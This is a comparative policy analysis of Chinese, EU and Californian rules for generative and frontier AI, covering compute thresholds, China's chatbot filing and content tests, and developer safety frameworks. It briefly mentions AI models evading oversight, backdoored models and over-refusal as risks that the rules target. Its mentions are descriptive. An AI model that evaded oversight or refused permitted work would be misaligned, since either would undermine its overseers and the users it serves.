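Compute thresholds can also miss small specialised models that are dangerous, a problem Newsom raised in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047. A model trained on genetic sequences might help someone design a pathogen even if its training took a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations. Lowering the threshold would not be enough, because SB 53 covers only models trained on broad data and built for a wide range of tasks. The Commission's power of designation is also limited to general-purpose models. Biden's 2023 order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The Chinese export draft instead lists particular abilities. AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would need a licence if it met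 certain benchmarks, whatever its size, but only for export.

Compute thresholds also capture little of what happens after training. A model may become far more useful when someone gives it a web browser, a way to run code or several hours to work on a problem, and none of this adds to training compute. California counts the developer's later fine-tuning, which helps when the improvement comes from more training. The Chinese service test is more flexible in one respect, because a new public feature can bring new obligations even if the underlying model stays the same. But the test depends on what the public can use, so a feature for a small group of skilled private customers might escape it.

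Training compute can make sparse models, such as the hypothetical one, look weaker than they are. ChinaTalk argues that this matters especially in China, where companies are short of chips and often choose mixture-of-experts designs to save computation. It considers total parameters a much better guide to the leading Chinese models, but notes that developers choose this number and could keep it just under 2 trillion. Parameter counts can also make a model look stronger than it is, since a very large model trained on too little data may perform poorly.

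The revenue test can also miss a start-up that has billions of dollars from investors but no product. Such a company may have almost no revenue while it trains one of the world's most capable models. If it passed the compute threshold, California would still treat it as a frontier developer but would exempt it from the heavier duties. Lawmakers presumably wanted to protect small firms, and revenue is easy to check, but past sales have little to do with the danger of a model that a company has not yet sold.

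### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of these objections because they want compute only as a first filter. A regulator can apply it before training begins, when nobody can test the model. Large training runs cost so much that a high threshold exempts nearly all companies. Rules based directly on capability would require testing every model first, and a developer that wanted to avoid regulation might not try hard to bring out its model's dangerous abilities.

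A compute threshold can also cover some harmless models without burdening their developers much. In Europe, a provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk. In California, a frontier developer with modest revenue has fairly light duties.

The reply is that missing a dangerous model is worse than catching a harmless one. Testing will show that a harmless model is harmless, but if the filter misses a dangerous one, the law may never require anyone to examine it. Evidence from China suggests that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP could miss dangerous models. The Straits Times reports that Chinese start-ups made significant progress in 2026 in closing the gap with American leaders, and names Kimi K3 among their models. Yet according to estimates cited by ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model had crossed 10^26 FLOP by 20 October 2026. This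 suggests that a developer can come close to the leading models while staying outside all three American state laws, though it does not prove that Kimi K3 is dangerous.

Training-compute thresholds will probably become less reliable as training methods improve, because developers will need less computation to reach a given level of ability. A legislature can lower the threshold, but it would have to keep doing so, and each cut would bring more companies with ordinary products under the rules.

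Timing and cost are therefore strong reasons to use compute as a test, but they do little to justify using it alone. The EU's design is better in principle, because its lower threshold catches models like the hypothetical one and the Commission can add others that fall below it. But the Commission has to notice those models and be willing to act, and developers have little reason to volunteer the evidence. China's commerce ministry faced the weakness of relying on compute alone when it borrowed the American figure, so it added tests for size and ranking. Without them, its entry on the core technology of large models would have applied to none of the models that Chinese companies had released.

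## Who carries the duties: service providers or model developers

Once a model or service comes under the rules, someone has to test it, report what goes wrong and fix it. When one company trains a model and runs the only chatbot that uses it, that company clearly should do this work. But often one company trains the model, another hosts it and a third builds an app on it. Because China's rules start with the service and the Western ones with the developer, they divide the work differently.

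### Service providers and technical supporters in China

GB/T 45654-2025 defines a service provider as an organisation or individual that provides generative AI services "in the form of interactive interfaces, programmable interfaces ..." (CSET translation). The definition covers a company that puts a chat window on a model it rents from someone else, and also a company that sells access to its own model to the public through an API (a programmable interface). The law firm Han Kun (2023) reads the Interim Measures similarly, and warns that even a test version may count as a public service once enough people are trying it.

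The standard sets no separate duties for the company that trained the model. Under it, service providers should filter training data, check the model for backdoors (hidden triggers that make it misbehave) and keep the computers used for training separate from those that run the model for users. An app builder that rents a model through an API can't do most of this, because it has no access to the training data or the weights.

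Article 9 of the Interim Measures gives the service provider the legal responsibility of a content producer. Earlier Chinese internet rules distinguished people who produce content from platforms that carry it. A chatbot company has both roles, so it is responsible for the text its chatbot generates and must also police its users as a platform would.

The Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), which took effect seven months before the Interim Measures, divide the duties differently. They distinguish the service provider from its technical supporter, meaning an organisation or individual that gives the service technical support. Both must keep training data secure and regularly review their algorithms. Both must also assess the security of tools that generate faces or voices, or that generate other material touching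 on national security or the public interest. But only the service provider has to verify users' identities, review what they enter and what the system produces, dispel rumours and handle complaints.

Under this division, a company may file the same model twice in the registry, because each filing depends on the company's role in the product. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, gives the example of ERNIE, a model made by the Chinese company Baidu. Baidu has one filing as a service provider, for the ERNIE app and website that consumers use, and another as a technical supporter, for products it sells to businesses.

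### Apps that use a filed model

An app builder doesn't always have to put the underlying model through a full filing. A guide from the Guangzhou city government describes a lighter procedure, called registration (*dengji*), for public services that directly call a model already filed, through an API or otherwise. Local cyberspace offices handle registration, whereas provincial offices pass full filings up to the CAC.

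Registration probably eases the difficulty with training data, since the model's owner has already dealt with the regulator. But the app builder is still a service provider, so it has to monitor what its app produces and accept complaints, and the standard recommends that it tell the public which foundation model it uses. Registration, the lighter procedure, is also available only if the model's owner has filed, so an app built on an unfiled foreign model couldn't use it.

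The filing requirement is less clear when an app builder fine-tunes a filed model (trains it further on new data). The builder may need a full filing of its own, because it is doing more than calling the model directly.

By 30 June 2025, 439 services had completed filing and 233 apps or functions had completed registration, according to MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025). By 1 November the totals were 611 and 306, according to GMT8 Press' *73 new generative AI services have been filed* (2025). There are about twice as many filings as registrations, which is surprising because one model can support dozens of apps. Perhaps many companies alter their models enough to need a full filing, or many small apps have never registered.

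### Providers and downstream modifiers in Europe

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether free or for payment. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a company as the provider if, for example, it commissions a model from a contractor and sells it under its own brand. If a laboratory uploads its model to a public repository, the guidelines treat the laboratory as the provider, not the repository. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

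A company that builds an unmodified model into an app has duties only for its own AI system. The model's provider must give the company documentation covering the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, training data and technical requirements, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The nearest Chinese equivalent is a clause in GB/T 45654-2025 that requires API providers to describe the service's limitations and summarise the models and algorithms behind it.

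An app builder can still become responsible for a model it did not train. Suppose a developer outside Europe clearly forbids anyone to distribute or use its model in the EU, but an app builder puts the model in a European product. Under the guidelines, the app builder should count as the model's provider. It would then have to document training it never saw. A Chinese app builder faces much the same problem under the clauses on training data.

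The guidelines also cover downstream modifiers, who change a model without being its original provider or acting on that provider's behalf. A modifier becomes a new provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

The hypothetical Chinese model in the previous section took 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a modifier would have to use more than a third of that, or 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. For a model with 60 billion active parameters, that means training on over 13 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/40,000 of the original training compute.

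If modifiers can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the Commission replaces it with a fixed figure. The threshold is then a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. The Commission normally regards a model as general-purpose if its compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP.

The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet its test. It uses a relative threshold because fine-tuning on the same data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed threshold would treat large and small models differently. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines don't specify whether a series of smaller modifications counts together. A company that fine-tunes a model every month could eventually use more than a third of the original compute without any single modification crossing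 that threshold.

A modifier that becomes a provider usually has to document only its own changes and the new data it used. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the systemic-risk duties. Deciding who made the change can be hard, because many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an API without handing over the weights. The Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor in such cases.

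### Frontier developers in California

California's SB 53 places the duties on whoever trains a model above the compute threshold, with heavier duties for large frontier developers. It has no equivalent of Europe's downstream modifier. It defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use" for training, so a company that downloads someone else's frontier model and fine-tunes it using little computing power seems to fall outside the law. This is not certain, because the law counts the original training run together with later modifications when determining whether a model is a frontier model. But if such fine-tuning were enough, thousands of small companies could become frontier developers, which lawmakers said they wanted to avoid.

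SB 53 imposes no duties on hosts or app builders unless they are also frontier developers. It also does not make developers liable for what others do with their models, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes. An injured person would have to rely on another law.

### One model and its users

Suppose a company trains a model that exceeds every compute threshold, earns more than $500 million a year and sells access through an API. An online platform distributes the model or apps built on it. A small firm uses the API to make a homework app without changing the model, and a student asks the app for help with an essay. The table shows roughly who would have which duties in China, the EU or California.

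| Party | China | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer | Tests, monitors and corrects the model if it serves the public; may otherwise be a technical supporter | Tests for systemic risk, reduces it and reports serious incidents | Assesses catastrophic risk under its own framework and reports critical safety incidents |
| Host | Checks the app's filing if it runs an app store; is a service provider if it offers the model as a public service | No provider duties for merely storing the developer's upload | No duties |
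| App builder | Registers the app, monitors its output, corrects problems and reports illegal content | Duties for its AI system, but not for the model | No duties |
| User | Must not generate banned content and can lose access | No duties under the rules for models | No duties, but may report an incident |

If the app gives the student illegal content, the Interim Measures require the app builder to stop generating it, remove it and report it. The builder must also correct the problem, for instance by training the model further. It can add a filter within hours, but it cannot retrain a model it only rents. A lasting correction may have to come from the company that trained the model. Under the deep synthesis rules, the authorities can require both a service provider and its technical supporter to fix security problems.

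In Europe, a single bad essay would rarely count as a serious incident. If a serious incident did occur, the model developer would have to report it to the Commission's AI Office, along with possible corrective measures. But the app builder would probably see the problem first, and the developer might not learn of it until the builder or a user complained. California's rule has the same weakness. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, but a developer that sees little of what happens in other companies' apps may discover it late or never.

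### When anyone can download the weights

The most difficult case is a company that publishes a model's weights without running a service. In China, the Interim Measures probably don't apply to such a company, since it offers the public no service. The company doesn't fit the national standard's definition of a service provider well either, since a file of weights is neither a chat window nor an API, though the "etc." in the definition leaves some room. The standard's requirements concern services, and none is specifically about releasing weights.

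The older deep synthesis rules come closer to covering such a release. Someone who publishes a face-swapping model could be a technical supporter for every app that uses it, and would then have to assess its security. But the rules define a technical supporter as someone who supports a service, and don't specify whether publishing a model for anyone to download counts. Apart from the draft export controls, a company that only publishes weights seems to have few clear duties under China's AI rules.

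In practice, the gap is smaller for companies that also run public chatbots, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, because their services need a filing anyway. It is larger for laboratories that only do research. Bit Wise cites an estimate by the Chinese technology news site 36Kr that China had 305 models in May 2024, about 45 percent of them registered. Academic research institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to offer them to the public.

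Anyone else who launches a service with the downloaded weights becomes the service provider, whether or not they modified the model. If they put the model in a phone app, the standard requires users to activate the service through official channels. The app must also have a safety module, with keyword lists that update when the phone goes online. These rules depend on a provider staying in contact with each copy, and someone who downloads the weights to a laptop for private use has no such provider.

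The EU regulates the release of a model itself, because uploading a model to a public repository can place it on the market. But providers of free and open-source models don't have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for app builders, and those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, since releasing the weights may reveal little about either.

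The exemption applies only if the weights, the architecture and information on use are public, and the licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. A model doesn't qualify if its licence forbids commercial use or requires special permission above a certain number of users, or if the developer offers it only on its own website with paid advertisements. Developers may still restrict dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate.

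None of the open-source exemptions applies to a model with systemic risk, so the hypothetical model's provider would have to test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents even after publishing the weights. California has no exemption for open weights. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to others for purposes that include "modification" and "copying", which fits publishing weights well. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a model, and a large frontier developer must include summaries of its risk assessments.

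Responsibility is much harder to assign after someone else modifies a model's weights. In Europe, someone who modifies a model using more than a third of its original training compute will normally become a provider, but someone who removes its safeguards with a little fine-tuning probably will not. The Commission justifies this test partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the systemic risk. This implies that the original provider should try to foresee the effects of smaller modifications, though it can't supervise the people who make them. Under SB 53, the original developer may have to report a catastrophe caused by a modified copy if it learns of one, but the person who made the copy would probably have no duties to the state.

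### The case for each choice

The strongest argument for regulating service providers is that they can see how people use a model. Under GB/T 45654-2025, they should monitor what users type, employ enough staff for the size of the service and set rules for suspending users who repeatedly enter illegal content. A developer whose model runs on another company's servers usually can't do any of this. Service providers also know their audience. The maker of a homework app knows that many of its users are children, while the company that trained the underlying model may not know the app exists.

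However, a provider that reads every question to catch someone planning an attack can also catch someone asking about a banned political subject, and China's deep synthesis rules require providers to check users' real identities. Monitoring users can help prevent many kinds of harm, but it is also why China's rules are so effective for political control.

Only the developer can deal with dangers that arise before there is a service, by cleaning the training data, securing the weights and testing the model early. It can also correct a fault in the model once and protect the users of every app that relies on its API, whereas an app builder can protect only its own users. Making a hundred small firms each test the same model for its ability to help with a biological weapon would be wasteful, and most of them wouldn't know how.

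A defender of the Chinese approach could argue that regulating services reaches most leading developers, since they usually offer services too. That is reasonable for companies like Baidu, but regulating services gives the regulator power over a developer only once there is a service to file. If the developer publishes the model's weights first and launches a chatbot a month later, other people will already have access to any dangerous ability the model has.

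Service providers can monitor the apps they run, but nobody can monitor a private copy of an open-weight model. Open weights are therefore the clearest case for putting duties on developers, though developers have to meet those duties before release, while they still control the model. SB 53 accordingly requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, but not released ones.

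A better rule would give each task to the party able to do it. The developer would test the model and protect the weights, and the app builder would monitor users and report problems back to the developer. China's deep synthesis rules are closer to this than the Interim Measures that followed, because they at least distinguish between the company that supplies the technology and the company that serves the public. Europe's rules also make this distinction, but their documentation duty mostly requires developers to inform app builders, even though much of the evidence of harm will come from the apps.

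## How China tests a service before launch

A company that wants to offer its own chatbot to the Chinese public normally has to complete two filings. The first is mostly paperwork. In the second, officials test the chatbot before launch and can keep requiring changes until they are satisfied.

Much of what outsiders know about the second filing comes from interviews Bit Wise held between April and June 2024 with several Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through it. The lawyers sometimes contradicted one another. Their accounts are more than two years old, but an undated official guide from Guangzhou and the CAC's announcements from late 2026 suggest that the main steps are still in place.

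### Two filings for one chatbot

The CAC kept its existing algorithm registry and added a harder procedure, which the lawyers called large-model filing, although Article 17 of the Interim Measures, read alone, seems only to extend the registry to chatbots. One of the lawyers told Bit Wise that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later".

The older procedure is algorithm filing. According to the Guangzhou guide, the company first registers itself in the CAC's online system and, once officials accept that, submits four documents about the algorithm:

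- a signed commitment;
- an account of how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm security;
- a report on its own security assessment;
- a description for the public of how the algorithm works and what it is for.

The lawyers described this filing as largely a formality. For a product that doesn't face the public, the process may end here.

Large-model filing generally applies to public chatbots and image generators, including those the public reaches through an API. Some people in the industry told Bit Wise that officials interpreted "public" broadly and had applied the requirement to a few products meant only for businesses.

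### From application to filing number

Suppose a company in Guangzhou wants to launch a chatbot it has trained. It first reports to the provincial cyberspace office, which gives it a form. The company then runs its own assessment and prepares a file containing the assessment report, user agreement, privacy policy, rules for data annotators, list of blocked keywords and test questions. It also has to describe its training data and how it reviews content.

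The company submits two kinds of test account with the file, one with its extra moderation switched on and one with it switched off. Officials can therefore compare what users would see with what the model produces without the extra moderation.

The provincial office reads the documents and tests the chatbot. If it isn't satisfied, the company revises the documents or the model in response to the office's comments and resubmits. Once the province approves, the CAC reviews the documents and technology again at the national level. If the chatbot passes, it gets a filing number. Otherwise, the company has to go through the filing process again.

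Some of Bit Wise's sources had said that the CAC always starts the process and others that companies do, and some thought provincial offices only forwarded documents. According to the guide, in Guangdong province the company starts the process and the province does its own testing. The guide doesn't name the testers. Some lawyers believed that the CAC had hired outside agencies, but Bit Wise could not find out which. The government had not published the inspectors' questions, though everyone Bit Wise spoke to expected content security to come first.

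One lawyer remarked that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust its model and try again. Some companies may repeat this for a long time. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't calculate a rejection rate or see how many companies gave up. In February 2026, Beijing officials said that one-to-one guidance had cut the average filing time there to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). If that average covers only completed filings, it excludes companies that are still trying.

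According to Bit Wise, providers stay in contact with the regulator after launch, much as ordinary online platforms do. They must also show users the model's name and filing number.

### The procedure and the count in late 2026

A November 2026 guide by JT&N still separates full filing from the simpler registration for apps that call an already filed model. Registration involves more than giving notice. Under the Guangzhou guide, applicants for registration don't have to submit a security assessment report, but they are asked for the same keyword lists, test questions and test accounts as applicants for filing.

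According to Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a legal guide for companies, an app builder usually keeps access to the lighter procedure if it only writes prompts for a filed model or connects it to a company's documents. The builder may lose access if substantial retraining produces a model that it controls independently, but no published rule specifies how much retraining is too much. A company that downloads an unfiled open-weight model and serves it to the public from its own computers should expect to make a full filing.

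The Cyberspace Administration of China published the latest count on 20 November in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps or functions had completed registration. The earlier figures in the table come from Bit Wise, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Mondaq and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026).

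| Date | Services filed | Apps or functions registered |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | No figure |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

As ABC Color points out, these are not counts of models or of companies.

In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign that targeted, among other things, AI products whose owners had skipped filing or registration. Over the next six months, registrations rose by 80 percent and filings by 43 percent. The timing suggests that many owners were registering apps that were already running, though new apps must account for some of the increase.

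The procedure now covers AI that runs on a phone. Yesky's *苹果华为三星等品牌7款手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案* lists seven such services that completed filing in July 2026, including Apple's and Samsung's. Foreign companies file through a legal entity in mainland China, according to JT&N. Siemens completed a filing for its own model in December 2025.

Companion chatbots face an additional check. According to Han Kun, since July 2026 a service that simulates a human personality for continuing emotional interaction has had to submit a security assessment to the provincial office at launch, and again if it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Both thresholds measure audience size, as one would expect if the rules come from a fear of instability.

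### Registration or licensing

Scholars of Chinese AI policy disagree about whether to call this process registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Bit Wise quotes, reports that lawyers have observed that many AI firms are "merely required to register their security assessment filings with local offices" of the CAC and need no licence before launch. Sheehan thinks the registry has come to work more like a licence.

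A registry mainly gives the government information, while a licence lets it decide which models the public can use. A government that already licenses chatbots for content could add a test for dangerous capabilities more easily than one that only keeps a registry.

Sheehan seems to be right about large-model filing. Officials get access before launch, can demand changes, and issue a filing number only once the service passes. Bit Wise also concludes that regulators can keep a product offline if its content controls or other safety measures don't satisfy them. Zhang's description fits algorithm filing much better. It also partly fits the registration of apps, which local offices handle, but even there, under the Guangzhou guide, officials issue a launch number only after a review.

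Some evidence supports Zhang's side. The Interim Measures don't mention a licence, and the older rules they refer to allow filing after launch. More than 1,200 services have passed, and Beijing's officials seem eager to help companies finish the process. But the high number of passes doesn't settle whether the process amounts to a licence, because a licence can be required even if most applicants eventually get one.

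The informal process could be harder for a company to deal with than a formal licence. The Guangzhou guide sets no deadline for a decision, and Bit Wise's lawyers found that the procedure varied between companies and changed within months. They also said the regulator was struggling with the number of applications. In August 2024 the head of the CAC promised to streamline filing and lower its cost for companies. The shorter wait in Beijing suggests some progress.

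### What GB/T 45654-2025 asks for

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 is the closest thing to a published list of what these tests cover. It developed from a technical document that TC260 issued in February 2024. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud helped draft the standard, along with government bodies such as a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

The standard as a whole is recommended, and its main text sets two important limits, one on harmful material in training data and one on bad answers. The list of risks is in Appendix A, while the sizes of the question banks and most of the sampling rules are in Appendix B. Both appendices are labeled "for reference", so a company could in principle use other methods. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how fast they update their models.

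#### Training data

Before collecting data from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, the provider should check a random sample. If more than 5 percent of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy information", the provider must not use any of that source. It checks again after collection and applies the same limit. For example, if 6 percent of a forum's posts break the rules, the provider can't use even the harmless ones. If only 4 percent do, it can use the forum but still has to filter it.

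Under Appendix B, an assessor then checks the filtered data. People review at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of all the data, and at least 98 percent of that sample must be clean.

These limits still allow a large amount of forbidden material. The hypothetical model in an earlier section trained on 40 trillion tokens, and 2 percent of that is 800 billion. A model could learn a lot about a banned subject from that much text, so the provider also needs to control how the model uses what it has learned.

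The standard also requires providers who use foreign data, including data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, to combine it reasonably with domestic data. It sets no ratio, so what counts as reasonable is open to dispute for a language such as English, where most of the available text comes from abroad.

#### Keywords and question banks

The provider builds a library of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it at least weekly. The library must include at least 200 keywords for each risk under socialist core values and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. These minimums add up to 2,500, so the provider can decide how to distribute the other 7,500.

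It also builds three banks of test questions, updates them at least monthly and covers every language and type of output the service offers.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Subjects | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content | 2,000 | All 31 risks | 1,000 judged by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90 percent acceptable in each check |
| Must refuse | 500 | Core values and discrimination | 300 | At least 95 percent refused |
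| Must not refuse | 500 | China's political system, history and culture, and personal traits such as gender and age | 300 | At most 5 percent refused |

An answer in the first bank is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks. A chatbot can thus give up to 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000 and still pass. In practice a company needs a margin. If 90 percent of a model's answers to such questions are acceptable in the long run, luck decides whether a particular sample lands above or below the line, and it will pass about half the time. The standard error of a sample is

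√(p × (1 − p) / n),

where p is the long-run share of acceptable answers and n is the number of questions. With p at 92 percent and n at 1,000, this is about 0.9 percentage points, so the model sits more than two standard errors above the pass mark and will pass about 99 times in 100.

The 90 percent mark appears to apply to the model's output before the company filters it. The standard defines "model-generated content" as the model's direct output, without further processing. This would explain why officials want an account with moderation switched off. It also makes the mark harder to reach, because the company can't reach it just by filtering out banned words.

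A weakness of the test is that a model could learn to handle the company's 2,000 questions and still do badly on new ones. The company writes the questions itself, and the standard encourages it to use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. The standard does not require the questions used for training to differ from those used for the final check. The officials' own testing is therefore important, provided that they use different questions.

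### The 31 risks

Some accounts describe the whole list in Appendix A as political censorship. Most of it concerns other things.

| Group | Number of risks | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Socialist core values | 8 | Subversion; harm to national security, interests or image; separatism and threats to unity or stability; terrorism or extremism; ethnic hatred; violence and obscenity; false and harmful information; other content prohibited by law |
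| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health and other grounds |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Intellectual property, business ethics, trade secrets, unfair competition and other violations |
| Rights of other people | 7 | Physical or mental health, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy, personal information and other rights |
| Accuracy and reliability | 2 | Gross errors, and answers that are no help to the user |

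The last group matters mainly for services with higher safety needs, such as medical information, financial information and critical infrastructure.

Even among the eight risks under core values, only three are plainly political: subversion, harm to the nation's security or image, and threats to unity or stability. Many democracies also restrict others on the list, such as the promotion of terrorism or ethnic hatred. "False and harmful information" could cover a fake cure for cancer or a true story that an official denies, depending on who decides.

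But the tests give political content more weight than its share of the list. The eight core-values risks are about a quarter of the 31, yet they account for 1,600 of the 2,500 keywords that the standard assigns to particular risks. In the main bank, each core-values risk and each kind of discrimination needs at least 50 questions, while each commercial or personal risk needs at least 20. The bank of questions that the model must refuse doesn't have to cover the commercial and personal risks.

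The list of 31 risks doesn't explicitly include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or loss of control. A question about making a pathogen could fit under terrorism, danger to another person's health or "other content prohibited by laws", although the terrorism entry is about promoting terrorism, not giving someone technical help to commit it. A careful company might include several such questions, but a company could meet every minimum in the appendix without any.

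### What the tests reward in a chatbot

A chatbot could pass the must-refuse test by refusing anything to do with politics, so the third bank tests whether it refuses too much. This bank must include at least 20 questions on each of 13 subjects, including China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs", and the chatbot may refuse no more than 15 in a sample of 300. A filter that blocked every mention of Mao Zedong would probably stop too many ordinary history questions to pass.

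The company therefore has to teach the model to tell these questions apart and answer the permitted ones acceptably. For example, the model should answer a student who asks how the National People's Congress works, but the answer must not harm the national image. The standard also asks providers to bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". Scientific knowledge and mainstream perception will rarely conflict in chemistry, but the mainstream perception of a disputed event in Chinese history may be the official account, since the public has had little access to any other.

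A specialised chatbot doesn't have to answer questions on every topic. The provider of a medical chatbot, for example, can leave history out of the questions the chatbot must answer, but then has to include history among the questions it refuses.

These incentives should make a chatbot refuse more questions on the most sensitive subjects and give more official-sounding answers on the rest. The second change is harder to notice because the user gets a fluent reply and may not know what is missing. Measuring only refusals would therefore underestimate the effect of the rules. A chatbot that had learned to give the approved answer instead of refusing might even appear to have become more open.

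The filing's effect on a model's answers is also hard to measure, because Chinese and American models differ in their training data as well as in the tests they face. A gap between their answers can't all be due to the filing. The best comparison would be between the same model's answers before and after the rounds of correction, with moderation on and off. The company and the regulator could do this with the test accounts, but outsiders usually see only the finished service.

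Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately avoids the filters on the company's website, but the model keeps any behavior that the company trained into it to pass the tests. If the company publishes the same version that it filed, users in other countries will get some of the effects of a Chinese content test, although the Chinese rules don't apply to them.

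## What Western frontier laws make developers do

Under Western frontier laws, the developer writes its own safety plan, chooses most of the tests and decides which results would be alarming, then reports to the public, a regulator or both. Some companies worked this way before any law required it, and the American state laws largely make the practice mandatory. No Western regulator has a question bank that a frontier model must pass before release.

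### From company policy to law

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Such a framework sets out the levels of ability that would make a model dangerous, the tests for them and the safeguards the company will apply at each level. Anthropic developed its policy with METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and METR published a more general proposal later that month. As Zhang and colleagues recount, Holden Karnofsky later described the general structure as "if-then commitments", meaning that if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place. People who disagree about how soon a model will be able to do X can still agree on Y.

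In May 2024, twenty companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and three Chinese firms, signed similar commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to assess their models before release and to set thresholds for intolerable risk. If they couldn't keep a model's risks below those thresholds, they would not develop or deploy it. They also promised to publish their frameworks, but Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the twenty did not.

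California's lawmakers acknowledged in SB 53's findings that the major developers publish frameworks voluntarily, but added that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. The findings appear in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law.

### The plan and its thresholds

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must write a framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including:

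- how the company sets and checks thresholds for dangerous capabilities;
- which safeguards it applies when a model reaches one;
- how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- how it protects unreleased weights;
- how it manages risks from internal use, including a model getting round its oversight.

SB 53 defines a catastrophe but leaves each company to decide which AI abilities could lead to one. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's policy has thresholds for weapons engineering and autonomous AI research, while OpenAI's covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Even when two companies worry about the same ability, the law doesn't require them to set the same threshold.

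New York's amended law covers the same ten subjects as California's. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject, whereas the text from the New York State Senate requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A New York official would therefore have firmer grounds for rejecting two vague paragraphs on biological weapons. The state's Department of Financial Services can also write rules and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois uses California's wording, and its framework duty starts in 2028.

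The EU's AI Act starts with duties instead of a plan. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties:

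- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- record and report serious incidents;
- keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure.

A company can't avoid these duties by writing a modest framework. The Code of Practice sets out how to meet them. Its safety chapter requires signatories to write a framework for the four risks it names: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. According to Zhang and colleagues, signatories should define risk tiers by measurable capabilities, with at least one tier that current models have not reached. Signatories should also estimate when their models might pass the highest tier, so the authorities have time to prepare.

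### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

The main Chinese test measures how often a model gives an unacceptable answer. A dangerous-capability evaluation instead assesses the worst a determined user could do with a model. Testers may therefore switch off the model's safeguards, give it tools and let it try many times. Zhang and colleagues list three methods that developers use: question-and-answer tests of dangerous knowledge, multi-step tasks that the model carries out itself, and human uplift studies.

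An uplift study measures how much better people do with the model than with the other tools available to them. Suppose a company recruits 40 people with a little laboratory training and asks them to plan how to produce a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus. Half may use only the internet, and the other half may also use the model. Experts then grade the plans without knowing who had the model. The internet group averages 25 points out of 100 and the model group averages 50, so the measured uplift is 25 points.

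The company now has to compare that result with its threshold, which may be harder than it looks. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the difference is

20 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 6.3 points.

The true uplift could plausibly be from about 13 to 37 points. If the company had set its threshold at 35 points, it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that threshold, even though the measured uplift would be well below it. A real attack would also differ from the test, because someone with a good written plan may lack the manual skill to carry it out in a laboratory, while a real attacker might have months with the model instead of an afternoon.

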